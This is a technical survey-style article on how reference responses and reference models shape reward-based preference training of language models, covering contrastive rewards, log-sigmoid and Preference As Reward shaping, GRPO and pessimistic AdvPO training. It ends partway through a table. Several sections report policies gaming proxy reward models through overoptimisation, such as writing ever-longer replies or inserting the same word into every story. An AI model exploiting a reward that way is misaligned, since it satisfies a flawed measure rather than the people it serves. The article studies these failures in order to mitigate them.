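# When reference responses improve reward-based alignment of language models

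## What reference responses and reference models do in preference training

Preference training is a stage in building a language model in which people compare pairs of answers. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. This stage normally follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate answers that people wrote. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give the usual reason for preference training: people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, and a single correct response rarely captures qualities such as tone or safety.

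Many versions of preference training also use a reference. This can be a known answer to the prompt, or a second language model whose probabilities are used to keep the model being trained from drifting too far from it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts, uses both.

### From two answers to a reward

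In the post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date, which is at the beach the next day. The human-written summary describes a "first date after 3 years in a relationship" and calls him terrified, which doesn't quite match what he wrote. Two language models also summarised the post. In one model's summary, he is going out with a girl he met a few days ago, and in the other's, he is cycling to the beach for his first ever date and feels a bit nervous and excited.

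Here the prompt $x$ is the post, and an answer $y$ is a summary. A labeler reads the post and the two model summaries and picks one. If she picks the summary that mentions cycling, it becomes the preferred answer $y_w$, the other becomes the rejected answer $y_l$, and the triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ goes into the dataset. Stiennon and colleagues released about 65,000 such comparisons.

To learn from such choices one needs an assumption about how they arise, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model:

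$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $r^*(x,y)$ is the true reward, or the quality of the answer, which nobody observes directly. If the cycling summary's reward is higher by 0.8, the labeler picks it 69% of the time. If the two summaries are equally good, she picks each one half the time. The model uses one reward scale for all labelers and treats disagreement as noise. Disagreement is common. In the Reddit project, labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on only 73%.

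The next step is to estimate the reward. Developers take the fine-tuned language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next token, and attach a layer that outputs a single number. Let $e(x,y)$ be the vector that the last remaining layer computes for a prompt and answer (4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model) and let $\phi$ be a vector of weights of the same length. The reward model is then

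$$r(x,y) = \phi \cdot e(x,y),$$

and training looks for the $r$ that minimises the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$ over the dataset. A pair adds 0.37 to this sum when the model puts the preferred answer ahead by 0.8, and 1.17 when it has the pair backwards by the same amount. If $e$ stays fixed, the whole exercise is a logistic regression on the difference $e(x,y_w) - e(x,y_l)$.

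In practice $e$ usually changes during training too. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) say in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that they hold it fixed to make their theorems tractable. The weights $\phi$ arguably deserve closer scrutiny than $e$. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* that $e$ gets its breadth from pretraining on enormous amounts of text, while $\phi$ depends on the much smaller preference dataset. The resulting score $r(x,y)$ is the proxy reward.

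### What comparisons leave open

Take any reward model and add to each of its scores a number $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone. The difference between two answers to that prompt does not move:

$$\big[r(x,y_w) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_l) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

Since the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on this difference, the shifted model predicts every comparison as well as the original. *Poolwise* (2026) gives a short proof that pairwise accuracy and the ranking of answers within a prompt don't change either. It also shows that a model trained by regression on absolute ratings can't be shifted freely, because its loss pulls the scores for each prompt towards the rated average. With comparisons, scores of 1.2 and 0.4 for the two beach summaries work as well as 101.2 and 100.4. A single score therefore has no meaning by itself, and a gap between scores for two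 different prompts has little more.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and had them score the same answers from 1 to 20. On reasoning prompts, the accepted answer's score had an average variance of 4.71 across the models, but the gap between the accepted and rejected answers' scores had an average variance of only 0.09. Most of the variation in scores was therefore an offset common to both answers, which comparisons cannot determine. On chat prompts the two figures were 4.22 and 2.37, so the gap, which is the part that matters, also varied substantially across models.

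A related limitation of the linear form, as Liu and colleagues note, is that comparisons provide information about $\phi$ only along directions that affect reward differences. If no two answers in the dataset differ in some feature, the data don't determine that feature's weight.

Reference answers are first used here to set the zero point of the reward model's scores. After training their reward model, Stiennon and colleagues shifted all its scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. Ouyang and colleagues did the same with labeler-written answers in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, explaining that they could do so because the shift doesn't change the loss. The shift makes scores easier to read, since a positive score is now above the references' average. But it changes every score in the dataset by the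 same constant, so the offsets between prompts remain as arbitrary as before.

### Training the policy near a reference model

The language model in training is the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The usual objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average proxy reward of the policy's answers. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, normally the policy after supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over prompts and the policy's answers. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the reference model. If the policy produces an answer ten times as often as the reference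 model does, the penalty for that answer is about $2.3\beta$ in units of reward.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take over from earlier work:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The best policy is the reference model reweighted by reward. Suppose the two model summaries are the only possible answers, the reference model produces the cycling summary 20% of the time, and the rewards are 1.2 for that summary and 0.4 for the other. The best policy then produces the cycling summary 27% of the time with $\beta = 2$, 55% with $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99% with $\beta = 0.1$. Adding $c(x)$ to both rewards multiplies both weights by the same factor, which cancels, so the arbitrary offset has no effect at this stage either. Rafailov and colleagues state this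 as a lemma.

Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's answers close to those on which the reward model was trained. The second purpose matters because of overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a regime in which a rising proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. A reward model overrates some answers and underrates others, and a policy that maximises its score drifts towards the overrated ones, often where preference data are sparse. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a toy case with three possible answers, in which the worst answer also had the noisiest score. A policy trained on the noisy scores alone ended up worse than its starting point in 39% of simulated draws. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same effect with real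 labelers. Light training against the reward model improved the summaries, but more training made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to the labelers' preferences.

### Two things with one name

A reference response and a reference model can sit side by side in one objective. Among the methods that Zhang and colleagues test is ordinary policy training with a term for reference responses added:

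$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The reference response $y_{\text{ref}}$ is an answer, such as the human-written summary of the beach post. Training uses its score, so it requires only a piece of text for each prompt. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a distribution over all possible answers. Training uses the probability it assigns to each answer the policy produces, which requires keeping a copy of the model and running it during training.

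Reference responses and reference models are easy to confuse because each can come from the other. The supervised model that Stiennon and colleagues used as their anchor had learned by imitating the reference summaries. Zhang and colleagues allow answers sampled from the supervised model to serve as reference responses, alongside good answers from annotators. Poor reference responses can therefore lead to a poor reference model, and vice versa.

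The exact solution shows that the best policy depends on $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It does not depend on $y_{\text{ref}}$ in the objective above, because the middle term is constant with respect to the policy when the reward function is fixed. A reference response can therefore help only if the objective does more than subtract its score from a fixed reward.

### What it means for a reference to help

The baseline objective is the same training objective with the reference term left out. Let $\pi_{\text{with}}$ be the policy that comes from training with the term and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the policy that comes from the baseline objective, with the same prompts, preference data, starting model and settings in both runs. The reference helps if

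$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\, y\sim\pi_{\text{with}}}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] \;>\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[r^*(x,y)\big].$$

Both sides of the comparison use the true reward, because overoptimisation can raise the proxy reward without improving the responses. Showing that the trained policy beats the reference responses is not enough either. Labelers preferred the summaries of Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time, so the references clearly did not limit the policy's quality, but this result does not show whether including them in training helped.

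The choice of comparison also matters. Zhang and colleagues compare several alternatives with their own method, which combines reference responses with a pessimistic treatment of the reward model. Their method without reference responses is the baseline objective in the sense used here. The objective with the constant middle term keeps the references but drops the pessimism, so a win over it is evidence about pessimism. Choosing a baseline for a reference model is harder, because leaving out the KL term removes the anchor altogether. Swapping one reference model for another at the same $\beta$ is a cleaner test of whether a particular one is any good.

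The true reward can't be observed directly, but there are two ways to estimate it. One is to ask people to compare the two policies' answers, which is slow and, given the agreement figures above, noisy. The other is a simulation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large "gold" reward model replaces the human labelers, a smaller proxy model learns from its preferences, and the policy trains against the proxy. Because the gold model can score any answer, experimenters can track the true reward throughout training. In such runs, the gold score first rises, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and then falls. Coste and colleagues explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that the gold model is generally much larger than the proxy to mimic human preferences too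 complex for the proxy to capture. Because the gold model is still a neural network, results measured against it are weaker evidence than results with people.

Preference training uses references in four main ways. Score comparison rewards the policy according to how its answer scores relative to a reference response to the same prompt. Pessimistic training evaluates a policy under the least favourable reward function that still fits the preference data, and uses reference responses to keep the evaluation from being too pessimistic. Reference-based grading compares an answer with a known one, using a language model or a simple measure of word overlap as the judge. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and anchors the policy to a reference model by comparing the probabilities the two models give to each answer in a pair.

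## Comparing each answer's score with that of a reference response

The obvious way to use a reference response is to subtract its score from the score of each of the policy's answers, so that only answers that score higher than the reference earn a positive reward. This can make training steadier. With a fixed reward model, it doesn't change which policy is best unless training applies a nonlinear function to the difference between the two scores.

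### Why subtraction leaves the best policy unchanged

Replace $r(x,y)$ in the usual objective with $r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})$. The reference response depends on the prompt but not on the policy, so its score comes out of the average over the policy's answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big\} - \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

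The last term is the same for every policy, so any policy that maximises the left side also maximises the expression in braces, which is the objective without the reference.

The argument doesn't use the formula for the best policy, so it also holds for the limited set of policies that a real network can represent, for any value of $\beta$, and for an average over several references. If the human-written summary of the beach post scores 0.9, subtracting that score changes the rewards of the two model summaries from 1.2 and 0.4 to 0.3 and −0.5, and the gap between them is still 0.8.

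In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) trained a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and found that subtracting a reference score for each prompt did not change performance, as the algebra implies.

### What subtraction changes during training

Training approaches the best policy by sampling answers and shifting probability towards those with high rewards. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the gradient of the expected reward as

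$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $b(x)$ is a baseline for the prompt (nothing to do with the baseline objective defined earlier). Any $b(x)$ gives the same average gradient, because the probabilities of all answers to a prompt sum to one, and so $\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = 0$. The spread of the individual samples around that average does depend on $b(x)$.

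Subtracting a reference score can greatly reduce the noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose the reward model scores the two beach summaries 101.2 and 100.4, which fits the comparisons as well as 1.2 and 0.4, and the policy currently produces each of them half the time. Take the log-odds of the cycling summary as the policy's only parameter, so that $\nabla\log\pi$ is 0.5 for that summary and −0.5 for the other. Without a baseline, one sampled answer contributes either 50.6 or −50.2 to the gradient, whose true value is 0.2. Training would need to average more than 60,000 samples to reduce the noise to the size of the true gradient. With a reference score of 100.9 as the baseline, the two contributions are 0.15 and 0.25.

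Standard algorithms already have a baseline, however, so a reference adds less than this example suggests. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the usual algorithm for preference training, trains a second network called a critic to predict the reward. A reference score can relieve the critic of learning each prompt's offset. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's mean score from each one. A reference score then cancels completely:

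$$\big[r_i - r_{\text{ref}}\big] - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\big[r_g - r_{\text{ref}}\big] = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g.$$

In GRPO, then, plain subtraction affects neither the optimum nor the variance.

A good baseline also does not protect against overoptimisation. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on clinical counselling with a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean. The preference reward model's score kept rising, while the score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. In creative writing, the benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 54.8, and by the end of that run almost every story contained the word "galactic".

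Subtraction has more effect when the training code also rescales or clips rewards, because the results of these operations depend on offsets. If one prompt's answers score 101.2 and 100.4 and another's score 1.2 and 0.4, the standard deviation of all four scores is 50, and dividing by it shrinks the gap between each prompt's answers from 0.8 to 0.016. If training first subtracts reference scores of 100.8 and 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.4 and each gap grows to 2. Rescaling also changes the optimal policy, since dividing the rewards by 50 has the same effect on it as multiplying $\beta$ by 50. Clipping can erase a preference entirely. A ceiling of 5 turns both 101.2 and 100.4 into 5 but leaves the centred scores unchanged.

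### Contrastive rewards

These side effects bear on the sizeable gains from subtraction that Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*. Before training starts, they sample up to five answers per prompt from the supervised model and score them with the reward model. During PPO, the reward for each new answer is its score minus the mean of the stored scores for that prompt. Sampling in advance keeps the extra computation low because the reference scores don't have to be recomputed during training.

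The paper's experiments used LLaMA 7B models trained on two dialogue datasets and the Reddit summaries, and compared their answers with those of ordinary PPO. GPT-4 judged each pair twice with the order reversed, and three annotators settled the cases where it called a tie or gave inconsistent verdicts. The contrastive policy's wins exceeded its losses by 17.7 percentage points on harmlessness prompts, 28 points on summaries and 6.1 points on a safety dataset. For helpfulness, one table gives 23 points and another gives 18.5. The percentages for summaries add up to 103. The harmlessness, helpfulness and summary comparisons used only about 100 prompts each, so the standard error on the summary margin is about 9 points.

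The size of the gain varied with the automatic judge. UltraRM, a public reward model, rated the contrastive policy higher than PPO on 54.4% of prompts from Anthropic's dialogue dataset and 51.8% from the safety dataset. With PairRM, another public model, the figures were 77.2% and 76.3%. When the starting model was Mistral-7B, contrastive rewards scored 6.90 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, against 6.88 for PPO. On a set of adversarial prompts, the model trained with contrastive rewards gave harmful answers 4.3% of the time on average, compared with 11.6% for PPO.

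Although the algebra suggests that subtraction should not improve the policy, it may do so partly by lowering variance. A single sampled answer gives a noisy estimate of how the supervised model usually scores on a prompt, and averaging several gives a better baseline. On both helpfulness and summaries, the margin over PPO rose from about 3 points with one stored answer per prompt to about 15 with three. But on harmlessness, one stored answer did nearly as well as five.

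The training recipe is another possible explanation. Shen and colleagues found that dividing rewards by their running standard deviation slowed learning, so they removed that step and multiplied the contrastive reward by the ratio of the average raw score to the average contrastive score. If those averages are 5 and 0.5, the multiplier is 10, which is equivalent to training on the raw reward with a tenth of the KL penalty. The ratio also depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point and can be very large early in training, when the policy is close to the supervised model and the average contrastive score is near zero. The comparison with PPO therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the subtraction.

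Shen and colleagues also argue theoretically that contrastive rewards give less weight to prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. They treat rewards as 0 or 1, where $c_0$ is the chance that the model scores a bad answer as good and $c_1$ is the chance that it scores a good answer as bad. The expected contrastive reward then contains the factor $1 - c_0 - c_1$, which shrinks as errors become more common. But the raw reward already contains that factor, because its expected value is $c_0$ for a bad answer and $1 - c_1$ for a good one, a gap of $1 - c_0 - c_1$. Subtracting the reference response's reward removes the $c_0$ common to both but does not change the gap.

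### A reward that flattens above the reference

Everything changes if the reward is a curved function of the difference. Wang and colleagues arrive at such a function by asking what training should aim for. They call an answer good if a labeler would prefer it to the reference response, and they want the policy to resemble the reference model restricted to good answers. With an adjustable strength, the target is

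$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(\text{good} \mid x,y)^{1/\beta}.$$

The usual objective with some reward $u(x,y)$ has the solution $\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(u/\beta)$. The two match when $u = \log P(\text{good} \mid x,y)$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that an answer beats the reference is $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}))$, so the reward to train on is

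$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

Its slope with respect to the proxy reward is $1 - \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, the chance that the answer loses to the reference.

| $r - r_{\text{ref}}$ | Chance of beating the reference | Value of $u$ | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | −3.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 95.3% | −0.05 | 0.05 |

An extra point of proxy reward adds almost a full point to the training reward when an answer scores well below the reference, but only a twentieth as much when it scores well above. Training therefore concentrates on poor answers and gains little by pushing good ones to extreme scores, where the reward model is most likely to be wrong. For example, few people would notice the difference between an answer that beats the reference 99% of the time and one that beats it 99.9% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the raw reward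 makes the best policy favour the better answer by a further factor of 10, while the transformed reward reduces that factor to 1.01.

The reference response is necessary because the log-sigmoid's slope changes with the score. Adding a constant $c(x)$ to every score for a prompt $x$ would move its answers to a steeper or flatter part of the curve, and comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine $c(x)$. Subtracting the score of a reference response to that prompt removes $c(x)$, since $(r + c) - (r_{\text{ref}} + c) = r - r_{\text{ref}}$. Wang and colleagues tested this by applying the log-sigmoid to raw scores, which is equivalent to using a reference score of zero for every prompt. The resulting policy was worse than one trained on the untransformed reward. Subtracting the reference score and applying the log-sigmoid helped only when combined.

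The transformation can also combine several reward models. Adding $\log\sigma$ terms for helpfulness and harmlessness gives the log-probability that an answer beats both references, provided the two judgements are independent for a given answer. An answer that beats each reference 90% of the time has the same total raw reward as one that beats them 45% and 99% of the time. The transformed sum is higher for the first answer, which is 1.8 times as likely to beat both references.

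### Where the curve should bend

The reference score decides which answers count as good enough. Wang and colleagues recommend a score that represents a good response, that the model can reach, and at which the reward model's predictions are still meaningful. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that". No stock reply works for helpfulness, so they sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the supervised model and trained two small predictors to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the scores for each prompt. Assuming a normal distribution, they set the reference score at the 85th quantile, about one standard deviation above the mean. This default worked well in their experiments. When they trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, they lowered the helpfulness reference to the 75th quantile, since a harder task keeps scores from reaching the flat part of the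 curve too soon.

The beach example shows the effect of a badly placed reference score. The reference model produces the cycling summary 20% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.5. With a reference score of 0.9, the best policy produces it 37% of the time, compared with 55% under the raw reward. A reference score that is too low stops training early. At −3, both summaries sit on the flat part of the curve, so their rewards are nearly equal and the best policy produces the cycling summary only 21% of the time. A reference score that is too high makes the log-sigmoid behave like plain subtraction. At 5, both summaries sit on the straight part of the curve, and the best policy produces the cycling summary 55% of the time, as it does under the raw reward.

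In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues varied the KL penalty and compared policies at equal distance from the supervised model. Policies trained with the transformed reward did better at every distance, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 judge. They also showed fewer signs of overoptimisation, such as answering in lists or telling users to consult a professional. Agreement between the judges matters because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the proxy and may share its errors. The log-sigmoid did better than the raw reward with a reference and worse without one, which is fairly clean evidence that a reference can help in the sense defined earlier.

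### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm. Their method, Preference As Reward, samples $M$ reference responses from the supervised model and rewards an answer with its average chance of beating them:

$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^{m})\big).$$

With one reference, the reward's slope is 0.25 when the scores are equal and 0.05 when they differ by 3 in either direction. The policy starts out as the supervised model, so its answers begin near the steepest part of the curve. Unlike the log-sigmoid, this reward increases little when a terrible answer gets slightly better. But it always lies between 0 and 1, so a single terrible answer can't produce a huge negative reward. Fu and colleagues argue that bounded rewards make the critic's prediction task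 easier.

In their main test, they trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples, using ten reference responses per prompt. They then used DeepSeek-V3 to compare each policy's answers with the supervised model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark. The table gives length-adjusted win rates after one pass through the training data.

| Reward | Uses a reference response | Win rate |
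|---|---|---|
| Raw proxy reward | No | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th quantile | Yes | 47.6% |
| Average of five reward models' weights | No | 60.7% |
| Rescaling by running minimum and maximum | No | 67.0% |
| Preference As Reward | Yes | 70.8% |

The policy trained on the raw reward collapsed completely, partly because the KL coefficient was only 0.005. Raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate in a separate test, so comparing against the collapsed policy makes every alternative look better than it should. Rescaling the reward by its running minimum and maximum is a stronger baseline. It needs no reference responses and came within four points of Preference As Reward, although its win rate fell during a second pass through the data while that of Preference As Reward stayed steady. Preference As Reward worked about as well with one reference per prompt as with ten, and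 with one it did substantially better than the plain sigmoid $\sigma(r)$, which is the most direct evidence that the reference helps.

The poor result for the log-sigmoid is harder to interpret. The log-sigmoid is steeper than the sigmoid everywhere, and twice as steep where the scores are equal, so the same KL coefficient restrains the policy less. Wang and colleagues tuned the penalty for each reward and compared policies at equal KL, which seems the fairer test.

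Fu and colleagues also found that the reward model's predicted probability that an answer beats the reference tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 0.8, above which the relationship weakened. At that probability, the answer's score is 1.4 higher than the reference's, and the sigmoid's slope is still 0.16, nearly two-thirds of its maximum. The sigmoid therefore slows the policy's move into the less reliable range but doesn't stop it. This fits their conclusion that the method has a limited effect on the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less.

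### References in group-based training

GRPO is a harder test for these methods, since it has no critic to stabilise and already removes each prompt's offset. Fu and colleagues ran it on four base models with Anthropic's dialogue data and GPT-5-nano as the judge. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate of the policy trained on the raw reward against the supervised model fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 as its proxy reward climbed. With Preference As Reward, the win rate also declined, but ended near 0.62. DPO, which uses no reward model, beat both at about 0.74. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw reward finished slightly ahead of Preference As Reward, at 0.84 against 0.81. The two Gemma2 models showed only mild overoptimisation late in training, with or without the reference.

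Besides the critic, part of the explanation may be that the version of GRPO in these runs divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which can undo the flattening. Suppose the two answers in a group lead the reference by 3.0 and 3.8. The sigmoid shrinks the gap between their rewards from 0.8 to 0.025, but after the division the better answer gets +1 and the other −1, as they would under the raw reward. In larger groups the sigmoid still changes the relative spacing of answers, but it no longer shrinks the overall size of the update. Ackermann and colleagues and Baldo and colleagues both use variants without this division, where a curved comparison would keep more of its effect.

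In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a reference response on empathetic conversation, a task with no checkable answer. They fine-tuned WorldPM-72B, a reward model that gives each answer a single score, on pairs in which the preferred reply was usually longer. The model picked the preferred reply in 98% of held-out pairs. As a training reward, it failed quickly under both GRPO and its variant DAPO, as the policy learned to write longer and longer replies until they hit the length limit.

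The team then replaced the raw score with WorldPM's estimated probability that a reply beats a fixed, high-scoring reference. Runaway length began after about 4,000 samples instead of about 3,000. The change delayed the failure but did not prevent it, which makes sense if the reward model overvalues length, because a reply longer than the reference still scores higher. The experiment both added a reference and converted an unbounded score into a probability. Subtracting a fixed reference score has no effect by itself in GRPO, where it cancels out, so the conversion to a probability must account for at least part of the delay. The evidence is two training curves, without human ratings of the two policies.

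Rounding the probability to a yes-or-no reward delayed the problem further. An answer earns 1 if it beats the reference and 0 otherwise, so a wider margin earns nothing extra. With this reward, GRPO learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures, because when all the rewards in a group are equal, subtracting their mean leaves zero. The final Echo-N1 model was trained with a different reward model, which reads both the answer and the reference. For this training, Zhang, Sun and colleagues chose references that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written and rated 3 out of 5, and discarded prompts on which the policy already beat the reference consistently.

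## Reference responses when training assumes the worst about the reward model

Subtracting a reference response's score doesn't change which policy is best if the reward model is fixed. It can change the best policy if training scores each policy with the least favourable reward function that still fits the preference data, because that function may differ between policies and depends partly on the reference response. Zhang and colleagues based their 2024 method, Adversarial Policy Optimization (AdvPO), on this idea, and used it to train policies both with and without reference responses.

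### The range of plausible reward functions

AdvPO starts from an ordinary reward model, whose score is $\phi \cdot e(x,y)$. Training on the preference data gives an estimate $\hat\phi$ of the weights, but nearby weights would explain a finite set of comparisons almost as well. AdvPO leaves the features $e$ as they are and considers every weight vector in a region around the estimate:

$$\|\phi - \hat\phi\|_M \le b, \qquad \|v\|_M = \sqrt{v^\top M v}, \qquad M = \epsilon I + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} e(x,y)\,e(x,y)^\top.$$

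The sum runs over all preferred and rejected answers in the preference dataset $D$, and the small term $\epsilon I$ ensures that $M$ has an inverse. The region is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions where the answers' feature vectors have large components and wide where those components are small. The number $b$ sets its overall size.

Suppose that answers have only two features, that $\hat\phi = (1, 0.5)$ and $b = 1$, and that $M^{-1}$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.01 and 1. The first weight can then be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, and the second anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5. The data show that more of the first feature makes an answer better, but not whether more of the second makes it better or worse.

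The uncertainty in a single answer's score is $b\|e(x,y)\|_{M^{-1}}$. Calculating it takes little compute because $M^{-1}$ stays the same throughout policy training, while an ensemble requires several reward models in memory. Zhang and colleagues tested it in a simulation with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy. The uncertainty rose as PPO widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked this gap less well, especially on Reddit summaries.

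The region is less rigorous than it looks. The theorem behind it guarantees that the region contains the true weights with a chosen probability, but it assumes an infinitely wide network. In practice, Zhang and colleagues chose $b^2$ by trying four values between 1 and 15 and keeping the one that stabilised the uncertainty late in training and gave the highest reward on validation prompts. The matrix $M$ also adds up the features of individual answers, although comparisons give information only about differences between answers. A feature's weight would therefore count as well known even if the feature had the same large value in every answer.

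### The max-min objective and its closed form

Because the reward is linear in the features, a policy's average reward depends only on the average features of its answers. Let $g = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[e(x,y)]$ be that average for the policy and $z_{\text{ref}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y_{\text{ref}}}[e(x,y_{\text{ref}})]$ the same average for the reference responses. AdvPO looks for the policy with the best worst-case lead over the references:

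$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\|\phi-\hat\phi\|_M \le b} \; (g - z_{\text{ref}})\cdot\phi \; - \; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The inner minimum has an exact solution. Write $v = g - z_{\text{ref}}$ and $\phi = \hat\phi + \Delta$, so that the lead is $v\cdot\hat\phi + v\cdot\Delta$. Only the second part depends on $\Delta$, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how negative it can be:

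$$v\cdot\Delta \;\ge\; -\|v\|_{M^{-1}}\,\|\Delta\|_M \;\ge\; -b\,\|v\|_{M^{-1}}.$$

The choice $\Delta = -b\,M^{-1}v/\|v\|_{M^{-1}}$ reaches this limit, so the objective becomes

$$\max_\pi \; (g - z_{\text{ref}})\cdot\hat\phi \; - \; b\,\|g - z_{\text{ref}}\|_{M^{-1}} \; - \; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the estimated lead over the references. It includes $z_{\text{ref}}\cdot\hat\phi$, a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. The references do affect the best policy through the second term, a penalty for uncertainty. The penalty grows with the distance between the policy's average features and those of the references, and it weights distance more heavily in directions where there is little data. Leaving out the references replaces $z_{\text{ref}}$ with zero, which penalises the policy for its distance from an imaginary reference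 answer whose features are all zero.

The reason for the difference is clearest in the least favourable weights themselves:

$$\phi_{\min} = \hat\phi - b\,\frac{M^{-1}(g - z_{\text{ref}})}{\|g - z_{\text{ref}}\|_{M^{-1}}}.$$

The worst-case weights depend on how the policy differs from the references. If both have a feature in equal amounts, it cancels, and its weight stays at the estimate even if the data determine it poorly. This is true of any part of the features that depends only on the prompt, because the policy and the references answer the same prompts.

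During training, AdvPO rewards each answer with $\phi_{\min}\cdot e(x,y)$ instead of $\hat\phi\cdot e(x,y)$ and subtracts the corresponding score for the reference responses. Because $\phi_{\min}$ depends on $g$, the reward function changes with the policy.

### Four possible answers

This example uses the two-feature reward model from above, with no KL penalty, and assumes that the model's estimate is exactly right, so $\phi^* = \hat\phi = (1, 0.5)$. There are four possible answers. The best, $u$, has a lot of both features. A dull one, $d$, has a little of the first and none of the second. Answer $z$ is good but not as good as $u$, and $w$ is bad. The last three columns of the table give the closed-form objective for a policy that always produces the given answer.

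| Answer | Features | True reward | No reference | Reference $z$ | Reference $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
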